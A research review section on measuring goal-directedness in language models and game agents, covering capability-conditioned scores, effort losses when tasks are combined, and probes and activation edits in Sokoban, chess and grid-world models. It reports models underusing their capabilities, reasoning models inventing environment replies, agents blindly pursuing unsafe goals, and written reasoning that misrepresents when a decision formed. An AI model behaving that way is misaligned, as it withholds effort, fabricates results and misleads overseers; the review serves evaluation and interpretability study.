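*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests language models with three transformations that earlier researchers had used on chess engines: rotating a position without pawns by 180 degrees, mirroring it from left to right, and swapping the colours. A correct evaluation should stay the same or change in a known way. The transformations work unchanged on both kinds of system, which makes them a good model for a shared test. But they test whether a system evaluates equivalent positions consistently, not whether it would play differently if it had a different goal.

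The other comparison, from Google DeepMind's *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), gave both systems the same rules. A language model translated the written rules of each game, together with some recorded play, into a Python program, which a tree search then used to choose moves. This combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly in nine of ten games. Four of the ten were invented for the study, so neither player could rely on familiar play in them. But the comparison measured playing strength and did not include pairs of games that differed in a single rule.

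Such pairs would be easy to add, but translating the rules into code creates another problem. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found the same advantage for search in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and examined how to check the translated rules. The usual check compares the program's predictions with random play. A program can pass it and still be inadequate for good play, for instance because random games seldom reach situations where a rare rule matters. If a search player ignored a changed rule, the experimenter would have to check whether the code included that rule.

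## Separating goal-directedness from capability

A player that does badly under a changed rule may be indifferent to the result, or it may be unable to find better moves. This ambiguity affects every measure based on performance. Suppose two programs each win 60% of their games against the same opponent. One is weak but always plays as well as it can, while the other could win 90% but stops its analysis early. Both would get the same score on any measure computed only from their results, including known-utility MEG.

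Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in the interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, count competence as part of goal-directedness because an agent that can't achieve its goals poses less danger. They had models choose investments for a simulated business. GPT-4o generally earned more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often overspent its budget and made more arithmetic mistakes. But GPT-4o did poorly when the most profitable choices were illegal or went against company values, possibly because of its safety training. Low profits could therefore come from a lack of ability or from an unwillingness to use it.

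Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues try to separate goal-directedness from capability in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They measure a model's abilities on small tasks, work out how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compare that with its actual performance on the larger task.

### Performance as a share of capability

Their measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), is

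GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]).

R is the return, the total reward a policy earns on the task. E[R_π] is the average return of the observed policy π, and E[R_π₀] is the average return of a policy π₀ that acts at random. The maximum runs over all policies π* with the same relevant capabilities c as the observed system.

A system scores 1 if it does as well as its capabilities allow, 0 if it does only as well as chance, and below 0 if it does worse than chance. A score above 1 means the researcher has underestimated the system's capabilities. In the example of the two programs, if random play never wins, the weak program scores 0.6/0.6 = 1 and the strong one 0.6/0.9 = 0.67.

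GD is different from "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to pursue a user's goal even when it is unsafe or impossible. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2025) found this tendency in computer-use agents, using another language model as the judge.

The maximum in the formula is hard to determine because nobody can observe a policy that makes full use of a model's capabilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by choosing tasks that split into subtasks, testing the model on each subtask, and simulating an agent that matches the model's performance on each one.

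### Building the tallest tower

The simplest task, Information Gathering, takes place in Blocksworld, a text environment in which a model moves blocks by writing commands. The model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, but the model has to measure the blocks to learn their heights.

Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, or 1 cm for a 10 cm block. The prompt states that the readings are noisy, that repeating them helps, and that they are unlimited. Averaging four readings halves the typical error.

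In one run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's readings for block a ranged from 7.08 to 10.20 cm. The lowest reading alone would have made the block look shorter than b and c, which measured 7.92 and 8.15 cm. The model measured a and d four times each and then built the best possible tower from them.

Everitt and colleagues compute GD for this task in four steps:

1. They give the model a separate task, Height Estimation, in which it only has to find the height of one block, and record its error. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings and reported their average, 9.26 cm. The true height was 9.46 cm, so the error was −0.20 cm.
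2. They take the blocks from a real run of the tower task and add an error from the first step, drawn at random, to each block's true height. This gives the heights that a model measuring as carefully as in the separate task might have estimated.
3. They pick the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights and record the true height of that tower. For the random baseline, they pick any two blocks.
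4. They repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times and compare the averages with the towers that the model really built.

Suppose the blocks are 10, 9 and 8 cm high. The best two-block tower is 19 cm, and random pairs average 18 cm. If the simulated agent averages 18.8 cm and the model 18.4 cm, GD is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The formula does not use the height of the best tower, so a model that measures blocks poorly can still score 1 by matching the simulated agent.

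The simulated agent may not be the best one possible with the model's measuring skill, because it measures every block equally carefully. In the run above, Gemini 1.5 Pro took only one reading of each of the two shorter blocks and took the rest of its readings on the blocks that mattered. A model that does this consistently could match the simulated agent with fewer readings, or beat it and score above 1.

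### The other tasks and the models

In the three other tasks, the model must divide all the blocks between two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. Three blocks can be divided in 3 ways, four in 7 and five in 15.

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
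| Cognitive Effort | Name the best division into two towers, given the heights | Listing divisions, calculating tower heights, picking the best from a list |
| Plan and Execute | Find the best division, given the heights, and build it | The three above, and building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, find the best division and build it | All five |

Plan and Execute also includes disturbances. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

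The simulation for Cognitive Effort draws a count of the divisions the model listed in the separate task and selects that many divisions at random. It adds the model's typical calculation errors to their heights, takes the division that then looks best, and applies the model's typical errors in picking from a list. The simulation for Plan and Execute also includes building errors, and the one for the Combined task includes both building and measuring errors.

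Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and three versions of Google's Gemini (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash). Each model did every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds per setting.

The study excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. It also excluded runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. If some of those models had lost track of the goal, excluding these runs would make them look more goal-directed than they were.

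### How far the models fell short

Most models did not make full use of their capabilities, even when they had at most five blocks to arrange. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Several models scored about 1 on Cognitive Effort, but none clearly did so on Information Gathering or the Combined task. The top two models' scores on those two tasks were close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance.

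The paper shows the scores only in a chart. A forum post about it, *GDM paper*, reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4, without separating the tasks. The post concludes that the test is mostly saturated, so it could not show whether a later model was more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. This is compatible with the finding that most models fall short, but it means the tasks are better at detecting a lack of goal-directedness than at ranking strong models.

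The clearest sign of unused capability was that every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again. It did not, and went on to build a suboptimal pair of towers.

Taking fewer readings can be reasonable, since a model doesn't need the exact height of a block that is clearly too short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that fewer readings would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not.

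Plan and Execute gave a different result. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high GD because they built towers about as well within the larger task as they did separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had lower GD because they were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers but no better than the other models at the whole task. A score based only on performance would miss this difference.

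A longer conversation might also make a model less accurate, whatever its goal. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in some of the longer conversations. Text length therefore doesn't fully explain the shortfall in these models. Everitt and colleagues did not run this test on the other five models.

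### Consistency and motivation

The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They compared this ranking with two other measures of persistence. In one, a model is building a tower of 15 blocks when the tower falls down partway through, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Willingness to rebuild matched the goal-directedness ranking except among the Gemini models.

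The other measure was the number of readings a model took in Height Estimation before answering. The median matched the GD order except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean matched it much less well because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. A high number of readings can therefore result from a loop as well as from persistence.

This second comparison also exposes a weakness in GD. The errors in Height Estimation are meant to measure a model's capability, but they also depend on how many readings it takes. A model that always stopped after one reading, in both the subtask and the full task, would have large errors in both and score about 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. Their results support this, since performance fell when the subtasks became part of a larger task. The assumption makes it likely that a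 model uses more of its capability on the subtask than on the full task, but the model may still not use all of it. If the models with low GD also underused their capability on the subtasks, their true scores are even lower.

One experiment tested whether encouragement helps by adding a sentence to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions for the Information Gathering task. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. The paper reports that even the encouraged model stayed far below what its capabilities would allow. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the same model was close to full goal-directedness on the same task, and the paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

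A larger study found that discouragement has the more reliable effect. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten short prefixes on five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, using 1,305 varied tasks. Prefixes that called the task futile or meaningless reduced effort, quality and answer length. Prefixes that offered money, threatened punishment or gave encouragement had mixed effects that differed between models. A language model rated the effort and quality. The study did not measure GD, because it did not estimate what each model could have achieved.

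### Other explanations for a low score

A model may do badly on a composite task because it can't combine skills it has separately. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that models given examples of two simple tasks often performed only one of them when a question required both. Everitt and colleagues checked their logs for this problem and found that the models nearly always had the right plan, such as measuring first and then comparing arrangements. For the tasks with two towers, however, all the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The researchers told them in the prompt that the problem effectively required assessing every arrangement.

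A model might also take too few measurements because it is weak at exploring in general. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language models spent 50 rounds choosing which of two partners to give a job to. They usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes insufficient exploration to developers optimising agents to finish tasks in few steps.

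Everitt and colleagues also say that training may have taught the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. GD measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a model that pursued another goal effectively could score low.

### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published GD scores for newer models, but two studies from 2026 found a similar fall in effort in reasoning models, which the original tests did not include.

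*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on olympiad mathematics problems, given either one at a time or two in the same prompt. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview was given two problems, its reasoning fell from about 23,100 to 13,700 tokens per problem and its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.0%. The other four models also reasoned less and made more mistakes.

Models also behaved this way when they received a single problem after a long extract from Shakespeare, which did not add a second task or change the goal. The behavior therefore does not necessarily mean that a model cares less about each part of a larger task. The extract shortened the reasoning of Gemma 4 31B by about a third and lowered its accuracy from 72.7% to 67.0%. In Qwen3-32B, which was analyzed on easier problems, most of the reduction in reasoning came after the model had found its first answer,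 when it would normally have checked its work.

Rodionov and colleagues then took the reasoning Gemma had written after the Shakespeare extract and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose to 68.3% with the extract still in the prompt and to 71.8% with it removed, so the model was capable of much of the accuracy it had lost. A prompt asking for maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b write about 14% more with or without the extract, so the extract still halved the length of its reasoning.

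Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, put more problems into one prompt and used only problems that a model had solved three times out of three when it saw them separately. With ten science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy. In the open models, whose reasoning they could measure in detail, the number of reasoning tokens per problem fell approximately as

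T(k)/T(1) ≈ k^m,

where T(k) is the number of tokens spent on one of k problems. The median value of m was −0.54, so a model that had ten problems spent about 29% as much reasoning on each as it would have spent on that problem alone.

The share of reasoning lost was about the same for all problems, but models were most likely to fail on those that needed long reasoning. Different models also tended to fail on different problems. The average correlation between two models' losses was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the same model given different numbers of problems. A model's goal-directedness may therefore depend more on the choice of task than the consistent ranking in Blocksworld suggests.

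Li and colleagues attribute the losses to a badly set reasoning budget. Under the definition of GD, this still counts as a failure to use capabilities. But words such as "motivation" and "slacking off" fit less well, because a model may misjudge how much reasoning it needs while pursuing the goal as consistently as before.

### What GD would mean for AlphaZero

No one appears to have computed GD for a search-based game agent either. The analysis below applies the definition to such agents, using published measurements of their parts.

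AlphaZero has parts that seem to match natural subtasks: evaluating positions, suggesting moves, looking ahead and making the final choice. A researcher can run some of these parts separately, as Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did in a chess tournament. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%:

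| Program | Suggested moves only | Position values only | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

These tests do not isolate the subtasks cleanly, because switching off the search does not switch off all planning. To choose a move by position values alone, a program has to try each legal move and evaluate the result, which is a one-move look-ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) also reports look-ahead inside Leela's network, in the part that both outputs share.

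Playing without search also changes the network's task. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the visit counts it learned from are only a rough guide to the best move for a player without search. Such a player also reaches different positions from those in the training games. Its results may therefore understate how useful the network is within a search.

#### Predicting the whole from its parts

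Even with good measurements of a program's parts, a researcher would need to predict how strong a program with those parts should be. In Blocksworld this is simple arithmetic, because the estimated heights determine which tower looks tallest, but chess has no comparable formula. The obvious way to find out what AlphaZero's network and search can achieve together is to run AlphaZero. The observed program and the ideal one would then be the same, so GD would be 1 by construction.

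Estimating capability from the strength of one part of an agent gives a misleading answer. Based on the ratings above, AlphaZero would be expected to score about 0.49 using position values alone and 0.94 with search against an opponent rated 2000. If random play scores practically nothing against that opponent, GD would be 0.94/0.49, or about 1.9, which means the estimate of capability was far too low.

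Search can produce excellent play even when a network's outputs conflict. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes positions where AlphaZero's network suggested a winning move but its value estimate predicted a loss. Neither output was reliable without search, but the program played optimally with search.

AlphaZero's network also lacks the shortfall that Everitt and colleagues found in language models, which measure blocks less carefully when they have to build a tower as well. The network returns the same value for a given position and history whether a researcher queries it separately or the search queries it during a game, so making the evaluation part of a larger task can't make it less careful.

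#### Ways to score below 1

A search program could still score below 1 if the researcher counted capability that it doesn't use in play. The simplest case is a program that can search but whose programmers have switched its search off. Against the same opponent rated 2000, AlphaZero's suggested moves alone would score about 0.22, compared with 0.94 with search, which gives a GD of 0.23. AlphaZero's score would also be lower during training, when its programmers have it sample moves at random.

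A less artificial case is a search that makes poor use of a good network. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) improved the search without changing the trained networks, and playing strength rose by about 110 Elo points in crazyhouse, a chess variant, and 69 in chess. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero's search does not guarantee better moves than the network's own suggestions when it runs only a few simulations.

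If the improved chess search counts as what the network makes possible, the standard search has a GD below 1, but the value depends on the opponent. Against an opponent as strong as the improved program, the improved and standard versions would score 0.50 and 0.40, for a GD of 0.80. Against one 400 points weaker, they would score 0.91 and 0.87, for a GD of 0.96. It is also debatable whether a better search is an unused capability of the old program or a new capability.

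A fairer comparison would use the same networks and number of simulations for every agent and vary only the search rule. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) does this for six agents in chess and 9×9 Go. Dividing each agent's score by the best agent's would show how much of the networks' potential each rule realises. This ratio would measure the quality of a search rule that programmers wrote, whereas a language model's goal-directedness depends on how much effort the model puts into each part of a task.

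## Plans and goals decoded from inside the systems

A low score can come from a lack of ability, a lack of effort or a wrong picture of the situation, and observers often can't tell which from actions alone. Xu and Rivera's classifier for Llama used activations instead of actions, but it was trained to recognise types of fine-tuning. Other researchers have searched activations for something more specific, such as the location of a goal or the next few moves of a plan.

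### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A researcher might record the activations of a maze-playing network at thousands of moves, label each recording with the direction the network moved next, and train the probe on most of them. If the probe correctly predicts the direction for the remaining recordings, the activations contain information about the network's next move.

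A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe can detect more complicated patterns, but it is more likely to compute the answer itself from simpler facts about the maze. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on activations from an untrained network or on the raw input.

Decoding information accurately from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this possible mismatch between what a probe can decode and what the network uses as one of the method's main limitations. Predicting a model's later outputs from its activations also doesn't show that the model plans. *Latent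 Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although the task requires no planning.

To show that a network uses a plan decoded from its activations, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) includes this test in its definition, under which a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can predict the network's future actions from its current state, and if editing that state changes the actions as the simple model predicts.

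Probes can find information in a model's activations that has little effect on its output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied language models that complete rhyming couplets. Linear probes found information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all three model families, but changing the activations at that point had little effect on the rhyme in every model except Gemma-3-27B.

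### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, combines behavioural tests with probes. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text grid with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and the model's position. They prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each turn the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. They set its reasoning effort to low because at higher settings the model did not finish reasoning on large or crowded grids.

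The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide and had one of six wall densities, from fully open to a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They then used A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, to find the optimal moves.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. This decline could reflect ability alone, so Arghal and colleagues also compared grids of equal difficulty. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the success rate or the share of optimal moves.

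They conclude that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. The test may be weaker than it looks, because if start and goal are placed at random, a model with a habit of moving right would do better in some mirrored grids and worse in others, and the differences would cancel out. The size of the change in each grid would be more informative than the average change.

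Three further grids contained a key:

- **A key and a locked door.** The model had to fetch the key to reach the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.
- **A key and no door.** The key was useless, but the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Such moves were rare, since 97.2% of moves were optimal.
- **Two equally short paths, one with a useless key.** The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key.

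Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. For the grid with two paths, it would also help to know how often the model took the same path without the key, but the results table does not include this figure.

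### The model's activations before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason and the last three before it gave its answer. One probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to predict what was in that square. A linear version was right for only 39.1% of squares in 11×11 grids, while a small neural network reached 75.7%. The activations therefore seem to contain this information in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

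Depending on grid size, the neural network correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal squares and 72% to 100% of the squares where the model stood, but it also gave these labels to neighbouring squares. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the correct square, even on the largest grids. It identified walls less reliably.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not use its first predictions to guess the later ones. The results changed once the model had reasoned:

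| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | off by 3.16 steps | off by 2.67 steps |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | lower than before |

Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the grid and a longer plan to the choice of the next move. The model can still refer back to the grid in its prompt, so the lower accuracy for squares does not mean that it has lost the information.

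The evidence for a longer plan is weaker than the evidence for the next move. The baseline for the 7.3% result is the 0.1% that randomly guessing five moves would achieve. But paths often run straight for several squares, so a probe that detected only the general direction of travel would also easily beat random guessing.

#### Moves that suit a wrong map

If a model mislocates the goal and heads for the wrong square, its move is a mistake in the real grid but makes sense on its own map. Behaviour alone cannot show this, so Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. They conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

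Chance could account for part of that 57.9%. In a grid with few walls, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many mistaken moves would look correct even on a badly wrong map. The share was 88.4% in the sparsest grids where the model made mistakes and 37.4% in mazes, where only one direction is best. The paper does not report a comparison with randomly distorted maps, which would show how much is due to chance. The real grid also predicted about 87% of the model's moves, slightly more than the decoded maps did.

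#### Replacing the activations

To test whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues ran it on pairs of grids that differed only in the position of the model or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They then copied activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only when done at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer.

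Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so its success is little evidence of where a plan is stored. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between the decoded representations and the behaviour.

### Editing the written reasoning

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, looked for that link in the text the model writes. It used the same model in a 9×9 grid with a key and a door. The probe identified the model's exact position in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after. It was accurate to within one step in 95.5% of cases before reasoning and 60.8% after.

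The researchers stopped the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately, to track how its decision formed. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In nearly all cases where the text explicitly committed to a move, the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The text is therefore an incomplete record of when the model decides.

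Changing the text nevertheless had a strong effect. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen. In another test, they added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases if the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

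Editing activations was much less effective. Okcu and colleagues chose a stretch of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a probe could tell how decided the model was. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing only some components of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move, while replacing all the activations in the stretch did so in 20.8% of cases. They note that other edits might work better.

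Written reasoning that looks like a plan may also be a poor guide to how a model chooses. According to *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), language models write text structured like a tree search but base their decisions on a short-sighted mechanism. Part of the evidence came from changing the paragraphs about particular candidate moves.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

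In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine a type of recurrent network that plays the game well without a built-in search algorithm or model of the rules. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its activations are arranged like the board, with a separate set for each square.

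Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than equivalent probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

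For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. With patterns from untrained probes, the intervention succeeded in 4% to 34% of levels.

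Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on harder levels and found a larger gap between decoding and use. They report accuracy as an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
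| Next box to be moved | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The box probe could predict pushes about 50 steps ahead. Some of its edits seem to have failed because the network would not push a box into a position that blocked the level. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if it produced any alternative direction that did not block the level, the success rate rose to 82.5%. In most cases the network also returned to a better plan once the edits stopped. This is some evidence of goal-directedness, because a network that replayed a stored route would not be expected to correct it. But the researchers note that the network may have recovered because they edited only one square and left contradictory information in the others.

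The player's direction had a strong effect in Bush and colleagues' levels but a weak one here. The levels and edits differed, and a later study suggests another reason. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network keeps its plan in particular channels, which can be read without a probe. Each channel has one number per square, and a high number in a "box moves right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The channels for the player's movement matter only when the player is not pushing a box.

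Erasing what the plan channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. Editing the plan channels directly succeeded in 86.3% of cases for boxes and 53.2% for the player, while edits using the probes succeeded in at most 82.5% and 20.7%. The probes had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, so a weak result from a probe-based edit can mean that the probe found the wrong part of the network.

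### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that suggests moves, with the search switched off. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not. They then used a probe that compared the activations of pairs of squares to decode the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The probe was 92% accurate, against 15% when applied to an untrained network.

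To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues changed each position slightly so that the best move was different. They then copied the activations of one square from the changed position into the original. When they copied those of the square where the later move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell by a factor of about 6.6, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares reduced the odds by a factor of 1.7.

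They also found a component that passes information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the player's third and fourth moves and found signs that the network considers alternative lines. The effects varied greatly with the type of position. Probes also detected the opponent's replies, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used them.

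Even when the network uses look-ahead, the look-ahead may not determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the same network rated the winning move above the move the final layer selected. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, and interfering with it made the winning move even less likely. In 97.0% of them, the network's value estimate was also higher for the winning move than for the one it chose.

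Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe moves in the last layers. Pushing the activations away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions. The network had therefore worked out more in these positions than its moves showed, and a researcher who looked only for planning would overestimate how well it pursues a win.

Neither the Sokoban network nor Leela without its search is a search-based game agent. With AlphaZero or the full Leela program, a researcher can read the continuations under consideration, with their visit counts and values, directly from the search tree. With enough search, the full program also finds the winning moves that its network discards.

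### How the methods compare

The studies share a general approach, but few of their details match:

| Study | How the researchers read the plan | What they changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Linear probe for each square | Activations along a route | Long route taken in 56% to 99% of levels |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Linear probe for each square | Activations at one square | Box redirected in 49% of cases, player in 7% |
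| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | Directly from channels | The same channels | Box redirected in 86% of cases, player in 53% |
| Jenner and colleagues | Probe that compares two squares | Activations at one square | Correct move much less likely |
| Arghal and colleagues | Small neural networks | Activations in one layer, or in all | Never in one layer, always in all |
| Okcu and colleagues | Probes for the state, forced choices for the move | Activations, or written reasoning | 0% to 21% for activations, much more for text |

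The probes differ in how much they can compute, so their accuracies are not comparable. Decoding a route from the Sokoban network with a linear probe is better evidence of an explicit plan than decoding one from GPT-OSS-20B with a small neural network. The test cases also differ, since Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela had solved, whereas Arghal and colleagues included the runs in which the model made mistakes.

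The interventions give causal evidence for the game networks. The probe results for the language model are still only correlational, and the strongest causal evidence comes from the text it writes. The plans may really be in different places, since the Sokoban network has to keep its plan in its activations, while a language model can write its plan down and reread it. But researchers also know where to look in the game networks, because each square of the board has its own activations. Nobody has yet found an equivalent place in GPT-OSS-20B, which is far larger.

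### Evidence of planning, but no measure

These results are evidence of planning, but they do not measure goal-directedness. Arghal and colleagues call their method a framework and do not combine its results into a score. A probe's accuracy would be a poor substitute for a score because it depends on the probe and the test cases. So would an intervention's success rate, which partly depends on how skilfully the researcher edited the network.

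Decoding a system's plan is also not enough to identify its goal. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin might have had an easily decodable plan to run right, which on the training levels would have looked the same as a plan to get the coin. The goal location that Arghal and colleagues decoded is a fact about the grid, and a model could represent it without trying to reach that location.

The channels in the Sokoban network come closer to representing a goal. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare them to a value function, because targets raise the channels' values along a route and obstacles lower them. These learned values differ from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 points per step. The channels do not record a route's length, and the network tends to take shorter routes only because it completes them sooner. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.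 They conclude that the network pursues a goal through internal reasoning, although the 2024 study had found little evidence that it compares the values of competing plans.

Okcu and colleagues come closest to a number. Their belief–action gap is the value a system loses by not choosing the best move for the position it seems to think it is in:

R = max E_q[g(s, a′)] − E_q[g(s, a)].

Here q is the probability that the probe assigns to each state s, a is the chosen move, and the maximum is over all moves a′. The function g is the value of the square a move leads to. The researchers infer these values from the model's choices, using a method related to the one behind MEG. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, so the model's moves became more consistent with its decoded beliefs and inferred preferences.

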